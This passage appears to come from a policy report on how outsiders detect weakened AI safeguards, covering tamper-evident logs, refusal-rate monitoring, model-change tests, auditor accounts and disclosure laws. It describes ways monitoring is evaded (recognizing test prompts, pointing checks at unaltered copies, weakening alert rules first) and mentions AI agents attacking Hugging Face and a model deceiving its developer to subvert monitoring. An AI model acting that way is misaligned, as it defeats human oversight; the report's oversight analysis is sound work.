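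Critics doubt how much they could learn from it. According to flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, Apple has since moved its most capable model onto NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud, and outsiders can't rebuild the software from its published source to check that they match. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out more generally that attestation identifies code but doesn't show that the code is benign, so somebody has to audit the source and be able to reproduce the program from it.

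Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, also offers attestation. Its *Verifying deployment* describes customer-side software that checks for genuine hardware and approved measurements, then encrypts requests so that only the verified environment can read them. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that, among the largest providers, Google and Amazon sell the underlying technology but don't offer attestation through their main AI interfaces, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't document such a service. Ansari considers offering it through the main interfaces achievable within two or three years and attributes the delay to product decisions rather than missing technology. A certificate tying each answer to its input, model and configuration would take perhaps five to ten years.

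Ansari found that these estimates of the mechanisms' readiness hold only if the company running the model cooperates. An executive who wants to remove a safeguard is in charge of that company and can decide which servers take part.

Apple's design and Certificate Transparency also have an advantage that AI safeguards lack, because phones and browsers enforce the logs by refusing to connect to anything unlisted, which protects their users. A safeguard against weapons protects other people from the user, and whoever holds account 4471 would willingly connect to a server that skips the classifier. Someone else therefore has to do the checking, such as a cloud provider that won't start an unlogged configuration, or an auditor who receives signed reports from every server. An auditor who tested only one server might see a compliant machine while the exempt customer used another.

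### What no log can do

Even when a log is complete and authentic, people still have to judge whether a change was legitimate, which is the hardest part. The entry for account 4471 would look the same whether the customer made vaccines or had bribed the manager. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* accepts that prompt histories can help establish who changed instructions, when and why, but argues that they don't determine how the model will behave.

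Staff can also keep a change out of the log. They might make it in a system that the log doesn't cover, which is apparently where xAI's outdated instructions were, or agree by telephone to ignore alerts about one customer. *Atlas* (2025) reduces the first problem by having software automatically sign and submit records of data, model weights and configurations during development. A company could do the same for thresholds and exemptions, and regularly compare the live configuration with the log, but software wouldn't record an agreement made by telephone.

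Someone then has to read the entries. Journalists read Grok's prompts because Grok was famous and the prompts were short and in English. A large company's configuration history could contain thousands of entries a month, nearly all of them routine. Automatic alerts can flag high-risk entries, such as new exemptions, and send them to someone outside the team that made the changes. Changes to the alert rules should also trigger an alert, because an insider could otherwise weaken the rules before making a high-risk change.

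### Does openness help attackers?

Publishing everything would create security risks. Chan notes that a list of the metrics a company monitors could help attackers undermine its filters, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious developer can study a public filter to find ways around it. The risk depends on what is published. Knowing that a threshold is 0.7 wouldn't much help someone who can't see the scores. The detailed rules of a weapons classifier could reveal what it misses and, in the worst case, help people make the weapons. The names of exempt customers would help thieves choose which accounts to steal.

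A company can keep the entries private and publish only the root of the Merkle tree. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) proposes this for records of how developers train models. If a court or regulator later demands the entries, it can check them against the published root, which would reveal even a single altered character. Short entries can be guessed, because anyone could fingerprint all 101 thresholds from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched. To prevent this, the company should add a long random number to each entry before fingerprinting it.

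Fingerprints preserve evidence but don't alert anyone. A stranger who watched the root would learn that something had changed on Tuesday, but not that an account had become exempt. If harm can follow within days, someone outside the company has to see the actual entries, and the obvious solution is to give an auditor or regulator a confidential copy. There is a precedent in Europe, where companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include the system prompt in their model reports, according to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026). For public documents, AI Futures Project suggests a middle course in which the company blacks out the dangerous passages and independent experts confirm that nothing else was blacked out.

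A confidential copy gives thieves another target, and the people who hold it may be too few or too busy to study it. Unless they also receive signed reports from the servers, they must trust the company that the copy matches the live configuration. With both the copy and the reports, an auditor could compare each night's configuration with the previous night's and ask about account 4471 the next morning.

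## Can outsiders detect a change that nobody announced?

Outsiders can detect some unannounced changes without seeing a company's logs. They can compare successive versions of its published documents, or send its models the same prompts over time and compare the answers. Comparing documents takes little time or money but covers only what the company publishes. Testing the models can reveal a change in the running system, but it rarely shows what changed or why, and testers with ordinary accounts can't see what customers exempt from the usual safeguards get.

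### Archives and document trackers

Open Terms Archive, a project that records the terms of online services, checks 56 documents from 12 generative AI providers twice a day. When the text of a page changes, its software saves a new version. The project publishes every version in a file named with the date and time of capture. A company can rewrite its own website but not these copies, so outsiders can use them to detect changes, as an auditor can use an old log fingerprint.

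The current collection began in November 2025. It is much narrower than an earlier one, Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, which covered 141 documents from 48 services until December 2025.

Open Terms Archive's *Memos* (2026) describes edits that contributors found in this way. In January 2026 the satellite internet provider Starlink began letting outside companies train AI models on customers' personal information unless the customers opted out. It also removed a sentence saying it did not knowingly sell user information. That month X changed its description of automated enforcement, but only in its British terms, so a tracker reading the site from another country would have missed the change. Most of the edits in *Memos* concern privacy and commerce, and none of the examples above weakened a safeguard against severe harm.

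In early March 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, noticed that Anthropic had deleted several voluntary commitments from its transparency hub. Anthropic had made them with the Biden administration in 2023, and they included pledges to share information on managing AI risks. The company appears to have given no notice of the deletion, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Within days of the discovery, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark responded publicly that the company still intended to honour the commitments, as People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported. The deletion therefore may not have changed what Anthropic did.

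Trackers also raise false alarms. In July 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial tracker, logged a change to OpenAI's usage policies even though the wording was identical in both versions. Someone still has to read the real changes and recognize which ones matter, as Steven Adler did with OpenAI's reduced testing commitment.

A company's documents can also lag behind its products. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer reasoning. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing safety evaluations applied. It later said it had done further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher concludes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*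 that users had probably been using an unannounced model for seven days. The score doesn't prove this, since longer reasoning also raises scores, but it gave outsiders a reason to ask which model was running when no document had.

### Repeating the same prompts

Early attempts to measure such changes were expensive. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of the models behind ChatGPT, including GPT-4, on several benchmarks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that this took thousands of queries and that the versions were openly different. The study therefore did not uncover hidden updates. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

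Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that tracks refusals by prompting GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot every two weeks to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. The researchers froze the text of the pages, so any change in the answers comes from either the AI system or chance.

Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%. OpenAI had not announced either change. Both made the models stricter, but tracking refusal rates in this way would also reveal a loosening.

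The rise on abortion came from only two pages, so chance was a serious possibility. When GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion also rose, Dai and colleagues sent it four of the prompts another 100 times each. It explicitly refused to repeat the page "Abortion" 88 times and "History of abortion" every time, but never refused a control page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds, which shows that a single run can mislead on a borderline prompt. The researchers concluded that refusals had probably increased, but they had no 100-run sample from before the rise to compare with.

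The system also undercounts refusals, because it searches for phrases such as "I can't repeat" and misses cases where a model leaves out or replaces a passage without saying so, as newer models increasingly do. The measured refusal rate could therefore fall because a company changed how its model declines requests, even if the model gave no more help than before.

### How many prompts does it take?

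To monitor a safeguard against severe harm, a tester would send harmful requests and count the refusals. Let p₁ and p₂ be the refusal rates in two periods and p̄ their average. The number of prompts needed in each period is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size.

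| Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Prompts needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | about 435 |
| 99% | 98% | about 2,300 |

In both rows, the number of harmful requests that get through doubles, but detecting the increase takes five times as many prompts when the safeguard is stronger. Stronger safeguards are therefore harder to monitor from outside.

Outsiders can detect a series of small changes much more easily if they have kept old test results. In the earlier model of a classifier, the first halving of the false positive rate raised the miss rate from 4.7% to 7.7%, and a tester would need about 1,000 prompts per period to detect that increase. After all four halvings the miss rate was 22%, and a tester with results from the original version would need about 60 prompts per period to detect the difference.

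A change that affects only some requests is much harder to find. If the fall from 95% to 90% applied to a random tenth of requests, the overall rate would fall only to 94.5%, and the tester would need about 31,000 prompts per period. Companies often release changes gradually for good reasons, so a tester may miss the start of a rollout.

False alarms also accumulate. Someone who tests once a month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year in which nothing changes. Dai and colleagues track 52 categories of topics, and a 5% test on each would produce two or three false alarms per round on average. The sensible response to an alarm is a second, larger test, as in the 100 reruns.

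### Detecting any change at all

Other researchers test whether a model has changed in any way, without assessing whether it has become more or less safe. They run their tests through APIs, the interfaces that let software use a model, and use the term "endpoint" for a particular model offered by a particular provider.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one set of answers from a trusted copy of a model and another from the endpoint. They score the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which the text is the same, then calculate:

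difference = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. In simulations with 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that were watermarked or compressed to save money. The researchers then audited 31 endpoints offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the version Meta had released, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang cofounded Together AI, one of the audited providers, and its endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this and say they shared nothing with any provider before publication.

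Meta publishes its models' weights, so Gao and colleagues could run a trusted copy. A related test in *DiFR* (2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the provider, but typically 100 from a local copy. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can run a trusted copy of those companies' main models, so outsiders have to compare an endpoint with its own past answers. They can't tell whether somebody had already weakened the model before they started collecting those answers.

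Newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with log probabilities, which measure how likely each possible token was. They average each token's log probability over several requests and measure how far the averages have moved. Over more than four months, they monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method only works on endpoints that supply log probabilities, and only 23% of those they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, do so.

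Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by looking for prompts on which a model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time. The researchers sent short random prompts three times each and kept those that produced different first tokens. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so the model then gives the same token every time. With an exact tie, an unchanged model would still give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, but the chance of this happening on five such prompts at once is 1 in 1,024.

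The table compares the methods on small, deliberate changes to open models. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last row comes from the 2026 study, which used more models, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Method | Answers per test | Accuracy | Yearly cost of hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of algebra questions answered correctly | 10 to each of 100 questions | 0.88 | $332 |
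| Model equality testing | 10 to each of 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities | 10 to one prompt | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Nearly tied prompts | 3 to each of 5 prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |

When the researchers used nearly tied prompts to monitor 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days, they found eight lasting changes. One matched Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Two more may have involved a similar replacement. The only evidence that the other five were real changes is the test itself.

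### Why these tests can miss a moved threshold

The manager in the invented case could raise the classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 without triggering any of these detectors, because the model would be the same and would answer "x" as before. The absence of detected changes at OpenAI's endpoints is therefore evidence about its models, but it provides little evidence about any separate classifiers.

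As with the nearly tied prompts, borderline cases are the most sensitive to change. To detect the manager's edit, a tester needs requests that score between 0.5 and 0.7. A vaccine researcher, for example, could collect harmless questions that the classifier blocks and resend them every week. If many suddenly got through, the researcher would know that something had changed.

A tester who sends only harmless questions can't tell whether the threshold moved or the classifier improved. The tester would also have to send harmful requests, which creates other problems.

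### Innocent causes

Most detected changes will have nothing to do with safeguards. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that providers adjust randomness settings, default system prompts and the software that runs a model, usually without documenting it. An auditor who compares an endpoint with a single reference setup can mistake these adjustments for a different model. Some changes are accidental. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them, even though they affected 16% of requests to one model at the peak.

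Researchers can filter out some of this noise. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a small change in randomness 8% of the time and a different underlying model 78% of the time. But it also flagged the same model 61% of the time after a change in its reasoning effort. A filter that ignores ordinary retuning could also hide a harmful edit, because authorized changes that weaken safeguards are often retunings themselves.

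An alert is therefore mainly a reason to ask the company, which may not answer. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details.

### Recognizable tests and restrictive terms

A provider can try to pass a test by recognizing it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that dishonest providers might detect benchmark questions and answer them with the proper model, or randomly mix answers from two models to make the substitution harder to detect. A test prompt that is just "x", sent every hour, is easy to spot. Dai and colleagues publish their whole dataset, so others can check their work, but companies can also see which pages to expect.

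Testers can keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly. Results from new prompts aren't directly comparable with earlier results, so testers should run the old and new sets side by side for at least one round. A provider that gave test prompts special treatment would also risk a scandal if anyone noticed. That risk deters a company more than it deters an insider who expects to leave soon.

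A provider can also obstruct testing unintentionally. Within one hour on September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring requests to GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter to allow at least 16 tokens of output. This blocked the one-token test through OpenRouter, but the test still worked on OpenAI's own API.

The companies' terms are another obstacle. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and found that restrictions on researchers varied substantially and complicated security research in particular. A tester who sends 435 weapons requests every month looks just like a person trying to build a weapon, and a company whose monitoring works should suspend the account. Reliable testing of the most important safeguards therefore usually requires the company's permission, and asking for it gives the company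 a chance to learn which account belongs to the tester.

### Auditors with accounts in several customer classes

Outside auditors of commercial models typically see only a fixed interface meant for users, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026). An auditor with an ordinary account wouldn't notice if the company switched off a classifier for another group of customers or for its own staff.

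A company that keeps a test account in every customer class could give an auditor the same access, plus an account with ordinary staff permissions. This would let the auditor detect changes that apply to a whole class, such as the reduced refusals that OpenAI plans for Daybreak Blue customers on Astra. The auditor could also compare classes on the first day, without an earlier baseline.

Testing more accounts takes more prompts. If the auditor tested five classes at the 5% level, there would be a 23% chance of at least one false alarm per round. Testing each class at the 1% level lowers that chance to about 5%, but detecting a fall from 95% to 90% then takes about 650 prompts per class (3,250 in all) instead of 435.

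The auditor's accounts should look like those of real customers, or an insider could leave the safeguards on for the auditor alone. Disguising the accounts is difficult in the more permissive classes, because companies verify applicants' identities and businesses. A few people outside the product team could approve them under the name of a cooperating customer and tell the enforcement staff only if the tests triggered an investigation.

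Even then, the auditor's account would show what accounts in its class normally get. If the manager exempted only account 4471, every test account would still give the expected results. To find that exemption, the auditor needs the company to run test prompts under each customer's actual settings, without using the customer's data. A classifier that scores only the text of a request gives it the same score whoever sends it, so if it blocks a prompt for one ordinary account, it should block that prompt for every other. One or two such prompts per account would identify every account that skips the classifier, and the auditor could compare those accounts with the register of exemptions.

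The tool that runs these prompts would have to test the live configuration, since an insider could otherwise point it at an unaltered copy. Even then, it would miss any exemption from monitoring, because a customer whose conversations nobody reviews gets the same answers as everyone else.

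## What must companies disclose when they change a safeguard?

As of December 2026, the main laws on advanced AI don't clearly require the company to report the exemption of account 4471, so outsiders have to search for it. California, New York and the European Union make large developers disclose changes to their published safety frameworks, but mostly leave thresholds, customer classes and exemptions to the companies. Illinois has also enacted a law on frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

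### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If the company makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

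The company doesn't have to keep the old version online, list the differences or explain what protection it has given up. A reader who didn't save the old text may therefore be unable to judge the justification for the change.

SB 53 also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they follow their frameworks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful supervision, or evading control.

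Suppose the manager's company announces that it has halved wrongly blocked requests but doesn't mention that misses rose. The announcement is true, so a court would have to decide whether the omission made it misleading. If the company claims that its weapons classifier screens every request, the exemption for account 4471 makes the claim false. But the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, which could protect the company if its spokesperson didn't know about the exemption.

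When a company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report that includes any "generally applicable" restrictions on use. These include the main rules of a usage policy but not an exception for one customer.

Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, the company must report it even if nobody is hurt. The law has no equivalent category for a manager who deceives the company to subvert monitoring. Tampering with a model's weights counts only if it was unauthorized and resulted in death or injury. So when a person weakens a safeguard with authorization, the company must report it only if it leads to a critical safety incident.

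### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. Companies may show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026. Enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were on the market before the rules applied, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

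The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers more kinds of change than SB 53 and sets shorter deadlines. Whenever a signatory updates its framework, it must add a dated changelog entry explaining how and why. It must also give the Commission's AI Office unredacted access to the updated framework within five business days of approving it internally. The signatory must assess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think its safeguards have become materially less effective.

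Companies must also write a Model Report for each model and give it to the AI Office without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The report describes all the safety measures, their limitations, the system prompt, and the differences between the versions on the market. The Code's examples of safety measures include filtering requests and answers and limiting access to vetted users, so thresholds and exemptions fall within its scope.

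A company must update the Model Report if something materially undermines its argument that the risks are acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, it must reassess the risks and finish the update before releasing the change. Moving a threshold probably qualifies as such a change, because the Code's glossary treats versions with different safety measures as versions of a model. But the company judges whether its argument has been undermined, and it doesn't need permission to proceed, whereas a US nuclear operator sometimes does. The company has up to five business days after approval to send the update to the AI Office, and can take another 15 if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report.

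For its most capable models, a company must generally update the report every six months even if nothing has gone wrong.

The Code's definition of insider threats includes senior management, which is unusual and welcome, but that part of the Code deals with theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release. An executive who loosens a classifier through the normal process does none of these.

### New York's RAISE Act

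New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, has the same 30-day rule and ban on false statements as SB 53. It requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

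Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, but doesn't cover safeguards. The office can write rules that require further reporting, including submission of the frameworks themselves. It could conceivably use that power to require regular totals of exemptions, which would make New York's law considerably more useful than California's for detecting authorized weakening.

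### Which changes the laws reach

The table shows when each kind of change triggers a duty to tell someone outside the company.

| Change | California SB 53 | EU Code | New York RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework text | Public within 30 days, if material | AI Office within five business days | Public within 30 days, if material |
| Usage policy | General restrictions, in the report on the next new or substantially modified model | AI Office, if the change undermines the case for safety, otherwise at the next periodic update | As in California |
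| Classifier threshold | No specific duty | As for the usage policy | No specific duty |
| Customer's class | No specific duty | As for the usage policy, and a class with fewer safeguards may count as a separate version | No specific duty |
| Single exemption | No specific duty | Only if it undermines the case for safety, or in general terms at the next periodic update | No specific duty |

A change to a safeguard can be illegal in California even if the company has no specific duty to disclose it. If a company's framework promises a classifier of a certain strength and an employee weakens the classifier below that strength, the company violates the law by failing to follow its framework. It doesn't have to report the violation, but it must not falsely claim to be complying with the framework.

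This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a company that promises less has fewer promises to break and fewer amendments to announce. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while SB 53 requires it to describe how the company "approaches" them. New York's stricter wording may lead to more specific frameworks if the state enforces it.

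### One exemption under three laws

Suppose the manager exempts account 4471 from the biology classifier on Monday, January 4, 2027, when all three sets of rules apply. The company's framework already allows exemptions for vetted customers, as Anthropic's does.

In California and New York, a company that changes a safeguard without changing its framework doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company. The 30-day rule applies only to framework changes. The company sends both states regular summaries of catastrophic risk, by default every three months, but these cover only internal use of its models.

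The AI Office probably doesn't learn of the new exemption either, at least at first. The Model Report should already describe the exemption scheme, and adding one account is unlikely to undermine the case for safety. The next six-monthly update might mention the scheme without listing the exempt accounts. But signatories must record their key risk-management decisions and supply evidence on request, so an official who asked about exemptions in February could probably find out about this one.

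If the framework promised that the classifier would cover every customer, however, the company must amend the framework before granting the exemption. If it approves the amendment on January 4, it must send the AI Office the new text and changelog by January 11 and publish the new text and a justification by February 3. The AI Office and the public then learn that the company now allows exemptions, but not that account 4471 has one.

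Suppose the customer uses the answers to make a toxin that kills ten people. Once the company finds out, it has ten days under the EU Code to report its model's involvement in the deaths. It might never report them to California or New York, because ten deaths are too few to meet those states' definition of a catastrophe. If 60 people died, it would have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York.

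### Exemptions for the federal government

SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the RAISE Act has the same exclusion. If a company gives a federal agency a model without a weapons classifier, its framework needn't address the dangers of the agency's lawful use. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk doesn't cover those dangers, and an employee who reports them can't rely on SB 53's protection for warnings of catastrophic risk.

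The exclusion doesn't cover unlawful activity, and it arguably doesn't cover someone who steals the agency's API key. The company must also keep any promises about government customers in its framework. However, SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, so a contract that required secrecy about an exemption might override a duty to disclose it. The RAISE Act has no such clause.

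States have good reasons to avoid regulating national defence, and publishing an intelligence agency's permissions could harm its work. But the defence exclusion is least reliable when officials plan to seize power with AI, which is the situation that worries Forethought most. These officials would probably describe each step as lawful, and an engineer who saw only the settings could hardly prove otherwise. Oversight would then depend on Congress, inspectors general and the courts.

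### Who decides what is material?

SB 53 doesn't define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025). The company first decides whether a change is material, and the attorney general can dispute that decision in court, but only after learning of the change.

This leaves companies a lot of room to decide which changes are material, since Anthropic described even its 2025 footnote on sophisticated insiders as minor. Anthropic published that edit even though SB 53 wasn't yet law. Under the law now, a less open company that honestly considered such an edit immaterial would have no deadline for publishing it.

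A better test would be whether the new text permits anything that the old text prohibited. It would have covered the footnote, and a reviewer could apply it without measuring risk. It would also cover trivial edits, but publishing a paragraph of explanation takes little effort. The EU Code already avoids the problem for frameworks by requiring a changelog entry for every update. For Model Reports, it again uses the word "materially", so a company could raise a threshold four times and decide each time that its case for safety still held. None of the three texts requires a comparison with a fixed baseline.

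During the 30-day period, a company may also be operating under rules that nobody outside it has read. If it breaks its published framework on June 10, it could claim that it had amended the framework on June 1 and still had three weeks to publish the change. Investigators would need reliable internal records to disprove this. The EU's deadline of five business days leaves a company much less time to invent such an amendment.

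### Public and confidential notice

A thirty-day deadline is reasonable if disclosure is meant to let the public judge a company's direction. But notice of a change that could enable an attack next week must quickly reach someone who can act on it, and it may include details too dangerous to publish.

The EU Code requires companies to send full documents to the AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. But confidential notice is useful only if the office has enough qualified staff to review it. When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and said the office needed many more highly qualified staff.

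California relies mainly on public notice. Companies may redact trade secrets and information whose release could harm security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and keep the original for five years, so an investigator can request it later. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments of internal use public, according to a California Legislature analysis, but lawmakers replaced this with confidential summaries. They also dropped a requirement, described in an earlier California State Assembly analysis, for annual outside audits starting in 2030. An auditor would have been well placed to compare a company's framework with its live configuration.

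In an August letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have reduced overlapping duties, but Californians might have lost their right to see a company's full framework and its justification for changing it, since the Code gives those only to EU officials. The enacted law allows a similar substitution only for incident reports.

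### Penalties and enforcement

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered by the main duties. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million. New York cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines on developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

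If the state had a 10% chance of discovering a hidden violation, the expected penalty in California would be at most $100,000, far less than a large customer may be worth. Bad publicity probably deters companies more. Neither deters an insider much, because the company bears both.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework in the way it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had rated high-risk, and OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026). No penalty is known to have followed. The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its rating of the model.

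California's largest case concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents running on experimental OpenAI models. The state opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public, according to the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

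The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments, after assuring the public that it conducted both under strict control and constant oversight. Removing safeguards for a test can be legitimate, because testers can't measure how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. For disclosure, the important question is whether OpenAI described its controls truthfully, which no court has yet decided.

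The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can also examine whether a company's safeguards match its claims. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) says the agency confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly sought documents on safeguards and safety incidents. A subpoena doesn't establish wrongdoing. The FTC's power over deceptive practices isn't limited to catastrophic risk, so it could cover a false claim in a usage policy or advertisement even where SB 53 doesn't apply.

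OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack on Hugging Face it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Meanwhile, a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

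### Employees who report a change

If no rule requires notice of the exemption for account 4471, outsiders will most likely learn of it from an employee. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe there is a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, they may report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate.

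An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report more likely than not contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. The quarterly sharing excludes any officer or director accused in a report, which is a useful protection when the accused is the chief executive.

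The whistleblower protection has gaps when a change is authorized. A sales engineer who notices the exemption probably isn't a covered employee, though California's general whistleblower law still protects reports of violations. Contractors aren't covered either, because lawmakers removed them from the bill. Even a covered employee may struggle to show a specific danger, because the exemption follows the framework and looks like dozens of others.

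The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Under the EU Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities. The Code leaves stronger protection to other EU law, but its drafters saw gaps in that law and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office.

A dispute at OpenAI shows that the consequences of sharing information can depend on whom an employee tells. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers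 in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. A company needs confidentiality rules, but an evaluator learns little if employees fear being fired for a candid answer.

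SB 53 may not help in such a case. Safety researchers could well be covered employees, but METR is a private organization and isn't among the recipients the law lists. A researcher who gave the same information to the attorney general would have a much stronger claim to protection. California could close this gap by adding to the list evaluators that a developer has engaged. Companies could also specify in their contracts with evaluators what staff may discuss and who settles disputes about it.

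### What the federal bills would add

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
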